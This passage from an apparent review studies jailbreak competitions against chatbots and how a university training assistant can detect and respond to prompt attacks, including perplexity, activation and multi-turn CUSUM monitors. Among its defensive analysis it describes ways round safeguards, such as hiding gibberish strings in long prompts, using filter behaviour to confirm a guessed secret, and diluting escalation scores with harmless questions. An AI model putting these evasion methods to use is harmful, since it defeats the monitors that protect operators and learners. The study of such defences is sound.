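Before the activity, respondents had been most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill, yet only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions when asked what they would check. This is a good reason not to use confidence as a measure of ability, in this study or in Wilson's. Wen and colleagues treat their ratings as self-reported confidence, not measured learning, and they didn't collect the worksheets, which would have shown whether students' decisions improved.

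Other evidence has the same limits. *SecureAI* (2026) reports on training for AI practitioners and found improvements through surveys and observation. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of US cybersecurity education that found little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods.

A better test would give students an unfamiliar assistant before and after the module and count how many weaknesses they found and fixed. Comparing them with a second class that learned the defences without attacking anything would show whether the attacks improved the results.

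### What large competitions revealed

Public competitions have far more participants, but they measure attacks and defences rather than learning. At the 2024 SaTML machine-learning conference, teams hid a six-character secret in a model's system prompt, defended it, and then attacked one another's defences (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). In Gandalf, a web game from the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password from a chatbot. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a randomised version for about five weeks (*Gandalf the Red*, 2025).

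| Competition | Attackers | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 people | Over 600,000 prompts | Players solved nine of ten challenges within days |
| SaTML | 65 teams | 137,063 chats | Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once |
| Gandalf experiment | 15,448 players | 279,675 prompts | 2.9% to 6.4% of those who reached the combined defence beat it |

Gandalf gives the clearest evidence on combining defences. Players faced a word filter, a language-model judge and a long defensive system prompt in random order, then all three together. Everyone who reached the combined level had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% of them beat it when the target was a general chatbot, 6.3% when it was a summariser and 6.4% when it was a chatbot limited to certain topics.

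The defences also caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues re-sent the last prompt from each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one. However, players reached the combined level last and could quit at any time, so boredom may explain some of the low success rate.

Even a strong combined defence can fail in a large class. If each learner had an independent 2.9% chance of breaking it, the chance of at least one success among 100 learners would be 1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

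At SaTML, attackers succeeded in about 4% of chats but still broke every defence. They succeeded more often in longer chats. Calculated from the published shares, their success rate was about 11% in chats with four to seven attacker messages, compared with about 3% in chats with one. Some of that difference may come from attackers continuing chats that were already going well.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found that filters can leak information. Some teams used changes in the replies to confirm that they had the right secret without using up one of their ten guesses. A training assistant that compares its replies with the reference solution has a similar weakness, because a learner could ask it to repeat a guess and see whether the filter blocks the reply. This could be a problem in an exam, but it matters little if the platform already tells learners whether an answer is right.

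All three winning defence teams planted false secrets in their system prompts. This trick is a poor fit for a live tutor, which could give an honest learner a false flag.

### What the defences cost ordinary users

A defence that refused everything would have been unbeatable at SaTML, so the organisers tested whether each model could still answer unrelated questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

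To measure how much defences hinder users, Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts and 60 legitimate prompts written to resemble attacks. For most defences, the share of users who got an answer differed greatly between the two sets. Security coursework is probably closer to the second set.

Defensive system prompts also made the answers they didn't block shorter and changed their content, especially with the longer prompt. Shorter replies aren't necessarily worse, particularly from a tutor that should give hints, but an operator who counts only refusals won't notice the change. Comparing answers to real coursework questions with and without the defensive instructions would show whether the explanations got worse.

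Pfister and colleagues also tried ending a session after several flagged prompts. With a limit of three flags, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate filters, because attackers often triggered a filter several times before succeeding.

Honest learners can reach that limit too. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of questions, a learner who asks 20 in a session has about a 0.7% chance of getting three or more flags. At 10%, the chance is about 32%. These figures hold only if the mistakes are independent, but a learner who keeps pasting the same error log could reach the limit much sooner.

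### Does the exercise teach misuse?

Critics of these labs can object that students might later use the techniques they learn against real systems, or that they might come to see attacking any chatbot as normal. Neither Wilson's quiz nor the survey by Wen and colleagues could show whether students later misused what they had learned.

Some indirect evidence bears on the first worry. HackAPrompt's players solved most of its challenges within days, and the attackers in the Talos logs often needed only a simple false claim. A student who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can therefore learn how without a course. A lab might still make the student faster or more persistent, and nobody has measured by how much.

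The second worry is that a student who earns marks for breaking one chatbot may think it's acceptable to attack the live assistant too. This worry is about attitudes, so it remains even though the techniques are public. Instructors can make this attitude more or less likely. An exercise on a public service, like the one at LMU, blurs the distinction a security course most needs to teach, between systems students may attack and systems they may not.

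Supporters reply that defenders need practice. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could already review code but tended to miss risks written in plain language, which suggests that ordinary security training isn't enough. The study supports teaching people to inspect AI systems, but the students didn't attack anything, so it gives no reason to think people have to attack these systems first.

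SaTML gives slightly more support for practising attacks. Two of its three winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, were also among the three winning attack teams. Attacking may have helped them defend, since many competitors correctly guessed that other teams would build defences like their own. But these two may simply have been the most capable teams.

The competition organisers weighed a similar risk when they published their data. Debenedetti and colleagues released all the chats because they judged that the narrow task made the risks very limited and that the benefits to research outweighed them. Pfister and colleagues added a licence that forbids offensive security work without the system owner's consent. The licence makes the rule about permission explicit, though it won't stop someone who means harm.

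On this evidence, a lab with a harmless target and a compulsory defence stage seems reasonable. The added risk is probably small, but there is little evidence that attacking teaches more than inspection would. A course could test whether the lab leads to more attempts to jailbreak the live assistant by giving it to half the class a few weeks before the other half and comparing the two groups' attempts during the gap. The test would need to follow the university's rules on monitoring.

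### Using the findings on the live assistant

Staff can reuse the class's attacks if students agree to this in advance. SaTML's participants accepted that their chats would become public, and Pfister and colleagues removed prompts containing personal information. Staff should then combine near-duplicates. The 137,063 SaTML chats contained 40,878 different first messages, but only 6,402 that differed in their first 20 characters. A class log with hundreds of attacks may likewise contain only a few dozen ideas.

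To reuse an attack, staff replace its goal. For example, they might change an attack that extracted a canary so that it targets the solution to a graded exercise. They then test the modified attack on a copy of the live assistant and, if it succeeds, add it to the regression suite.

Instructors should save failed attempts too. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of the prompts players tried in the practice area succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those they submitted for scoring. A class report containing only students' best attacks would make the target look far weaker than a log of all their attempts would.

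The handout also affects the results, so staff should keep a copy with the results. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Instructions with examples of harm led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. Students may respond differently from an AI attacker, but any handout directs their attention. For example, the three attack families in the George Washington lab don't include tool abuse, so its results can't show whether a live assistant's tools are safe.

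Success against the practice assistant is weak evidence that an attack would work on the live one. The practice assistant may use a much smaller model and deliberately poor instructions, and it holds a planted secret that the live assistant lacks. Gandalf's players beat three defences separately but still usually failed when the three were combined. Staff can use students' successful attacks as ideas for tests, but they can't tell how serious an attack is until they try it on the live system.

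It is also weak evidence of safety if novices fail to break the assistant. If 30 students each attack a copy of the live assistant and none succeeds, up to 9.5% of similar students could still break it, by the same 95% bound used for test attempts. The result gives no bound for a skilled attacker or for a student who has a whole term to keep trying.

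## Detecting unusual behaviour across sessions

A student who spends a term trying to get past the assistant's rules leaves a pattern that no single message would show. Anomaly detection looks for such patterns by comparing new behaviour with a baseline of normal prompts, sessions or account use. It doesn't need examples of the attack, so it could in principle catch a jailbreak that nobody has seen before.

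### Unusual prompts

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the earlier ones. If the model gave every token a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish strings like those GCG finds have far higher perplexity, so a filter can block prompts above a threshold.

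But a long prompt can hide a short string. If 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token string at the end has a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 16. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) notes that NeMo Guardrails checks for this by setting perplexity limits for the beginning and end of a prompt.

Security coursework is full of improbable text. A model can only guess each character of a random Base64 string, so the string's perplexity is about 64 per character. Password hashes and encrypted messages are just as unpredictable, and shellcode (machine code that an exploit makes its target run) is very unusual in a chat. A strict perplexity filter would therefore block honest questions in the cryptography module and let through a well-written false story.

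Another method compares prompts by meaning. The platform converts a sample of normal prompts to embeddings and measures how far a new prompt's embedding, e, is from their average, μ:

D = √[(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)]

The covariance matrix Σ describes how normal prompts vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. A request for a poem would be far from a sample of questions about Linux commands, but so would the class's first questions about buffer overflows. The platform could therefore flag much of the class on the first day of a new module.

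Embeddings can work well when a classifier also has labelled attacks to learn from. Corll cites DMPI-PMHFE, which combines embeddings with hand-written checks and reached 97.94% accuracy on a dataset of single prompts. That result is weak evidence of how well distance from normal prompts would work by itself.

### Looking inside the model

A harmful request inside a fluent story may have low perplexity and resemble an ordinary question. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to detect such concealed jailbreaks from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They separate a request's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the user presents it).

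The researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts that kept a goal and changed the framing, or the reverse, and built a set of 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to split a model's activations into a goal part and a framing part. Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing part:

1. Run about 1,200 harmless prompts through the model and record the framing part of each.
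2. Rescale the results so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the main directions, which accounted for 80% of the variation before rescaling.
4. Score a new prompt by s = ‖z − PPᵀz‖², where z is its rescaled framing part and PPᵀz is the portion of z in the main directions.
5. Flag the prompt if s is above the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts.

The score is high when a prompt's framing differs from the usual ones in directions where harmless framings vary little. The table compares the accuracy of FrameShield and JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. The last column covers kinds of goal absent from FrameShield's harmless reference prompts.

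| Model | JBShield | FrameShield | FrameShield, unseen kinds of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 89% | 75% |

FrameShield beat JBShield on every model, but its best result, 94%, fell to 65% on unseen kinds of goal. These figures are for the version that selects the model's most informative layer using 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts, so it needs some examples of attacks.

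Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the mistakes are false alarms. Even if learners' questions resembled the reference prompts, the 95th-percentile threshold would flag about 5% of them. The median participant in the SENSAI study sent 353 queries, which would produce about 18 false flags.

Learners' questions may not resemble the reference prompts at all. One of the attacks behind the dataset presents a malware request as a job for a hired security tester, much like a penetration-testing assignment. An operator would therefore need reference prompts from the course itself.

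An operator can usually read activations only in a model it runs itself, and the computation needed for such a model is manageable. Training the network for Llama 3 8B took about four hours per layer on one H100 graphics processor, or 128 hours for all 32 layers.

### Three blocks in a row

The session monitor in Maiorano's tutor counts consecutive blocked prompts and imposes a slowdown or cooldown when the count reaches a limit. It also flags sessions for automated review when prompts arrive too quickly. The monitor blocked nothing in his single-prompt benchmark, so its value is unmeasured. He plans to measure its precision, recall (the share of attacks it catches), false alarms per session and time to intervention in live use.

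He doesn't set a particular limit, but three blocks in a row is a natural one to try. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a share f of honest messages, each independently of the others. A run of three false blocks can start with a learner's first message or after any message that got through. For a learner who sends n honest messages, the chance of at least one such run is therefore about

1 − exp{−f³ [1 + (n − 3)(1 − f)]}

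Over a term of 353 messages, Prompt Guard's false positive rate of 3.6% would lead the rule to flag about 1.6% of innocent learners. Balanced NeMo's rate of 16.22% would lead it to flag about 72%. In a class of 720, that is about 11 students with Prompt Guard and more than 500 with NeMo.

False blocks probably aren't independent, though, since a blocked learner may paste the same error log again. Suppose the overall false positive rate is still 3.6%, but after one false block the next message has a 50% chance of being blocked too. The rule would then flag about 80% of innocent learners.

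The FPR may also be higher for some learners. Prompt Guard wrongly blocked two of the 21 legitimate prompts written as a curious beginner and none of the 22 written as a red-team tester. If the true rate for beginners were two in 21, the rule would flag about 24% of them, even if errors were independent. The sample is too small to establish that rate, but an operator should check whether the rule flags mostly beginners.

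The rule would also miss many attackers. Prompt Guard blocked 61.5% of the benchmark's attacks, so a learner who sent six such prompts in a row would trigger the alarm only about half the time. A learner who asked an ordinary question after every second attempt would almost never trigger it.

### Persistence and rapid rewording

If the filter gives each message a score, the platform can combine the scores instead of counting blocks. Corll shows that averaging them works poorly, because an average can never exceed the highest score. Twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as a single message that scores 0.5.

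Corll's alternative adds evidence together:

score = peak + 0.45m + 0.15(k − 1) + 0.2e + 0.7r

- peak is the highest score of any message
- m is the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern
- k is the number of different categories of pattern matched (if there are none, the third term is zero)
- e is 1 if the scores have risen steadily over the last three or more messages, and otherwise 0
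- r is 1 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message, and otherwise 0

The system blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in one category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the system blocks the fourth unless it has already blocked an earlier one. Three clean messages followed by one that scores 0.3 give only about 0.41.

This rule caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.20%). The harmless conversations were mostly real ChatGPT sessions, but Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from sentences in known jailbreaks that fell into the same categories as the rule's patterns. That makes these attacks easier to catch than ones in a learner's own wording.

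The term for repeated messages would block some legitimate work on a security course. It compares consecutive messages by their three-word sequences, and r becomes 1 when at least three pairs in a row share more than half of their sequences. That alone adds 0.7, which is enough for a block. A learner who pastes the same long script four times, fixing one line each time, would be blocked without typing any suspicious phrases.

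The term also ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens. The SENSAI student's six solution requests on one cryptography exercise were only about ten words long, so the rule would probably have missed them. An operator could adapt the rule by leaving pasted code out of the comparison, counting short messages and giving repetition much less weight.

### Gradual escalation

Some attacks contain neither repetition nor suspicious phrases. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that gradually become unsafe even though each message is acceptable on its own. Corll's rule caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, a dataset of such conversations, because its patterns don't capture the direction of a conversation.

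Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, did much better on the same dataset with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. Their detector uses the activations of Qwen2.5 7B to estimate the risk, rₜ, at each turn, and converts it to log-odds, Λₜ = log[rₜ / (1 − rₜ)]. It then updates a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from G₀ = 0

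κ is the baseline, and the alarm goes off when Gₜ reaches a threshold, A. Here is an invented example with κ = −2 and A = 4:

| Message | Risk | Log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −2.94 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | −1.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 30% | −0.85 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.41 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.41 | 4.96 (alarm) |

A filter that blocked only messages with a risk above 50% would have let all five through. But the total also falls when the learner asks something harmless. Each message with a 5% risk lowers the total by 0.94, so an attacker could cancel out a 40% message by following it with two ordinary questions.

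Yan and colleagues set κ to the average log-odds in harmless conversations. That suits short conversations, but in long ones the total tends to drift upward by chance because it can't fall below zero. If harmless log-odds typically vary by about 1 around their average, the total will be around 5 after 50 messages, which is above the threshold in the example. An operator should therefore set κ somewhat higher than the harmless average. Resetting the total with each exercise would also prevent the drift, but it would let a persistent attacker start from zero each time.

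When a total is just below the threshold, SafeDream uses a small network to simulate the next three turns, once as an attack and once as a harmless conversation. It raises the alarm early if the two outcomes differ enough. On three datasets, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. The five guardrails that checked each message separately raised an alarm, on average, only after the model had complied. TARS, a defence that retrains the model, had fewer false alarms than SafeDream but gave less warning.

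*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) directly measures how much earlier messages help JDPI, a detector that flags a conversation if any turn looks harmful. JDPI flagged 51.22% of harmless conversations when given only the current message, partly because each new message was another chance for a false alarm. The figure fell to 21.95% when JDPI was also given the user's earlier messages. The percentages match a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, which means false alarms fell from 42 to 18.

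| Detector | Performance on attacks | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JDPI, current message only | 93.7% caught | 51.2% |
| JDPI, with earlier messages | 95.8% caught | 22.0% |
| Corll's rule | 90.8% caught | 1.2% |
| SafeDream, three datasets | AUROC 0.908 to 0.915 | 6.6% to 8.0% |

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless conversations. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the test conversations differ. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) also points out that some datasets count every attempted jailbreak as an attack, while others count only successful ones.

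If the same rates applied to the 11,692 longer conversations in the SENSAI study, Corll's rule would raise about 140 false alarms over the semester and SafeDream would raise between 770 and 940. The true numbers could be much higher, because none of these datasets comes from a security course.

A language-model judge may be easier to adapt to such a course. *THRD* (2026) has a judge score each turn from 1 to 5 and feeds the scores into a running assessment. One version tells the judge that sensitive words alone don't indicate risk. Another also tells it to consider both a harmless and a harmful reading, and to give the lower score unless the structure of the request supports the harmful one. An operator could put the same instructions in a judge's prompt and test them on real coursework.

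### Changes in a learner's account

Account-level detection covers weeks of use, so it can catch attempts that a learner spreads over many exercises. SENSAI's conversation history restarts with each exercise, so the platform has to store the monitor's counts separately.

The simplest baseline is the learner's own past behaviour, but a course changes what learners do from week to week. In the data from Tompkins and colleagues, the average conversation had 3.8 queries in the Linux module and 8.0 in web security. A learner who went from 5 queries per conversation in Linux to 10 in web security might look suspicious because her use doubled. But she would have gone from 32% above the class average to 25% above it, so her use relative to her classmates would have hardly changed.

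The platform should therefore first compare each learner with others working on the same module, then check whether the learner's position in the class has shifted. Even this produces false alarms when it runs often enough. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would be more than three standard deviations above average. With 720 students and nine modules, that would mean about nine alarms per measurement per term, or nearly 90 if the platform tracked ten measurements.

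Real usage is skewed rather than normally distributed. SENSAI's participants sent a mean of 461 queries but a median of 353, because some used it far more than others. Ranking learners within the class therefore works better here than counting standard deviations, although someone will always rank first, even when nobody is behaving unusually.

There seem to be no published results for account-level detection on a training assistant, so an operator would adopt it without knowing how well it works. It is probably most useful for spotting stolen accounts, because a login from a new country followed by a sudden change of language and subject is easier to interpret than a rise in the number of questions.

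### Why anomaly detection disappoints

Network security faced similar problems with anomaly detection earlier. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why few organisations used machine learning to detect anomalies in their networks, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding new kinds of attack. They also listed practical obstacles, including highly variable traffic, the serious consequences of errors, too little training data and the difficulty of testing a detector properly. Another obstacle was the "semantic gap", in which a detector can report that something is unusual without showing whether it matters.

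Unusual behaviour is hard to detect in a training assistant's sessions because each module brings new vocabulary, so last month's normal questions are a poor guide to this month's. A baseline from last year's class would help, but only until staff change the exercises or the model. Real jailbreak sessions from security courses are scarce, so researchers test on artificial ones.

The semantic gap may be the hardest problem, because a struggling learner does many of the same things as an attacker. Both repeat themselves, reword their questions and come back after a refusal. One SENSAI participant sent nine messages in a row about a firewall exercise, mixing pasted commands with complaints that nothing worked. A detector would register persistence and repetition, although the student needed help.

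In that study's longer conversations, "Reactive" learners, who mostly pasted errors and waited for a diagnosis, completed fewer exercises than "Proactive" learners (87.5% compared with 90.7%). Alarms based on repetition would therefore tend to flag students who were already doing worse.

Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and a clear picture of the threat. On a training platform, a rule that detects repeated requests for the solution to one exercise is more promising than a general measure of how unusual a session is. The operator can first run the rule for a module without acting on its flags, while staff read a sample of the flagged conversations.

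### What happens after an alarm

Since most alarms will probably involve honest learners, the first responses should be ones that an honest learner would find useful or barely notice.

| Situation | Response | Cost to an honest learner |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm on an exercise | Explain what caused it and answer as usual | A few seconds of reading |
| More alarms on the same exercise | Give a hint and offer help from a teaching assistant | A less direct answer |
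| A burst of near-identical messages | Wait 30 seconds before each reply | Slower debugging |
| The pattern continues over several sessions | A member of staff reads the flagged messages | Some loss of privacy |

The hint should differ from what the assistant has already said. In the SENSAI survey, 28 students cited repetitive replies as a reason for stopping or reducing their use of it, so another generic hint could make matters worse. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that future tutors could detect Reactive conversations and pass them to an instructor or teaching assistant. This would help students who are stuck and also put a person in touch with those trying to extract the answer.

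A short delay mostly hinders automated attacks. A script that gets one reply every 30 seconds can make at most 2,880 attempts a day. The platform shouldn't use delays during a timed exam, where an honest student could lose marks by waiting half a minute.

Staff time limits how many alarms can be reviewed by a person. At five minutes each, reviewing the 140 false alarms estimated for Corll's rule would take about 12 hours a semester, and reviewing SafeDream's would take 64 to 78 hours. The operator can raise the threshold until the number of reviews is manageable.

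An anomaly score shows only that behaviour was unusual, so it should not count as proof of cheating. Staff who suspect misconduct need to read the actual messages and should follow the university's normal procedure. These graded responses don't apply to attacks on machines outside the lab, which still need to be blocked immediately.

### Duties that come with the logs

All of this requires the platform to store what students type and, for an assistant like SENSAI, what appears in their terminals. Before students use the assistant, the operator should tell them in plain language what the platform records, who can read the records, how long they are kept and what can happen after an alarm. The notice should mention the terminal and files, because students may assume the platform records only the chat.

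Consent works well for research. Before using the tutor, students in the SENSAI study chose whether to let the researchers collect their conversations. They chose separately whether to let the researchers link these to their survey answers and grades. Those who declined could still use the tutor. Security monitoring is harder to make optional, because a student planning an attack would opt out. An operator who makes monitoring compulsory can't rely on consent, and needs another legal basis and tighter limits on what it collects.

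The law depends on where the institution and its learners are. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, studied the guidelines of 43 universities in 12 countries. They name three laws that can apply:

- the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which governs access to student data and its sharing
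- the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has strict rules on consent and on collecting no more data than necessary
- Australia's Privacy Act 1988, which covers the handling of personal information

A public platform with learners in several countries may have to follow more than one country's laws, so the operator should get legal advice before turning on monitoring.

Ng and colleagues also warn that AI providers often say little about how long they keep data. They mention AllHere Education, whose collapse raised questions about what would happen to the student data collected by its chatbot for Los Angeles schools. An operator should get the provider's retention period in writing, and a promise not to train models on students' messages. The SENSAI researchers switched off such training for the APIs they used.

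The platform can often delete conversation text much sooner than scores, because a CUSUM needs only its latest total and a comparison with the class needs only counts. The operator could keep ordinary conversations for a few weeks, keep flagged ones until the appeal deadline passes, and delete the account-level counts at the end of the course.

Learners also need a way to challenge an alarm. They should be able to see the messages that triggered it and the reason for it, and to add their own explanation, such as that they pasted a long log or kept getting the same network error. A person who wasn't involved in the first review should decide the appeal, and the learner should keep access to the assistant in the meantime unless other people are at risk. If the appeal succeeds, staff should remove the alarm from the learner's record and reset the running total, because otherwise the next harmless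 question could trigger another alarm.
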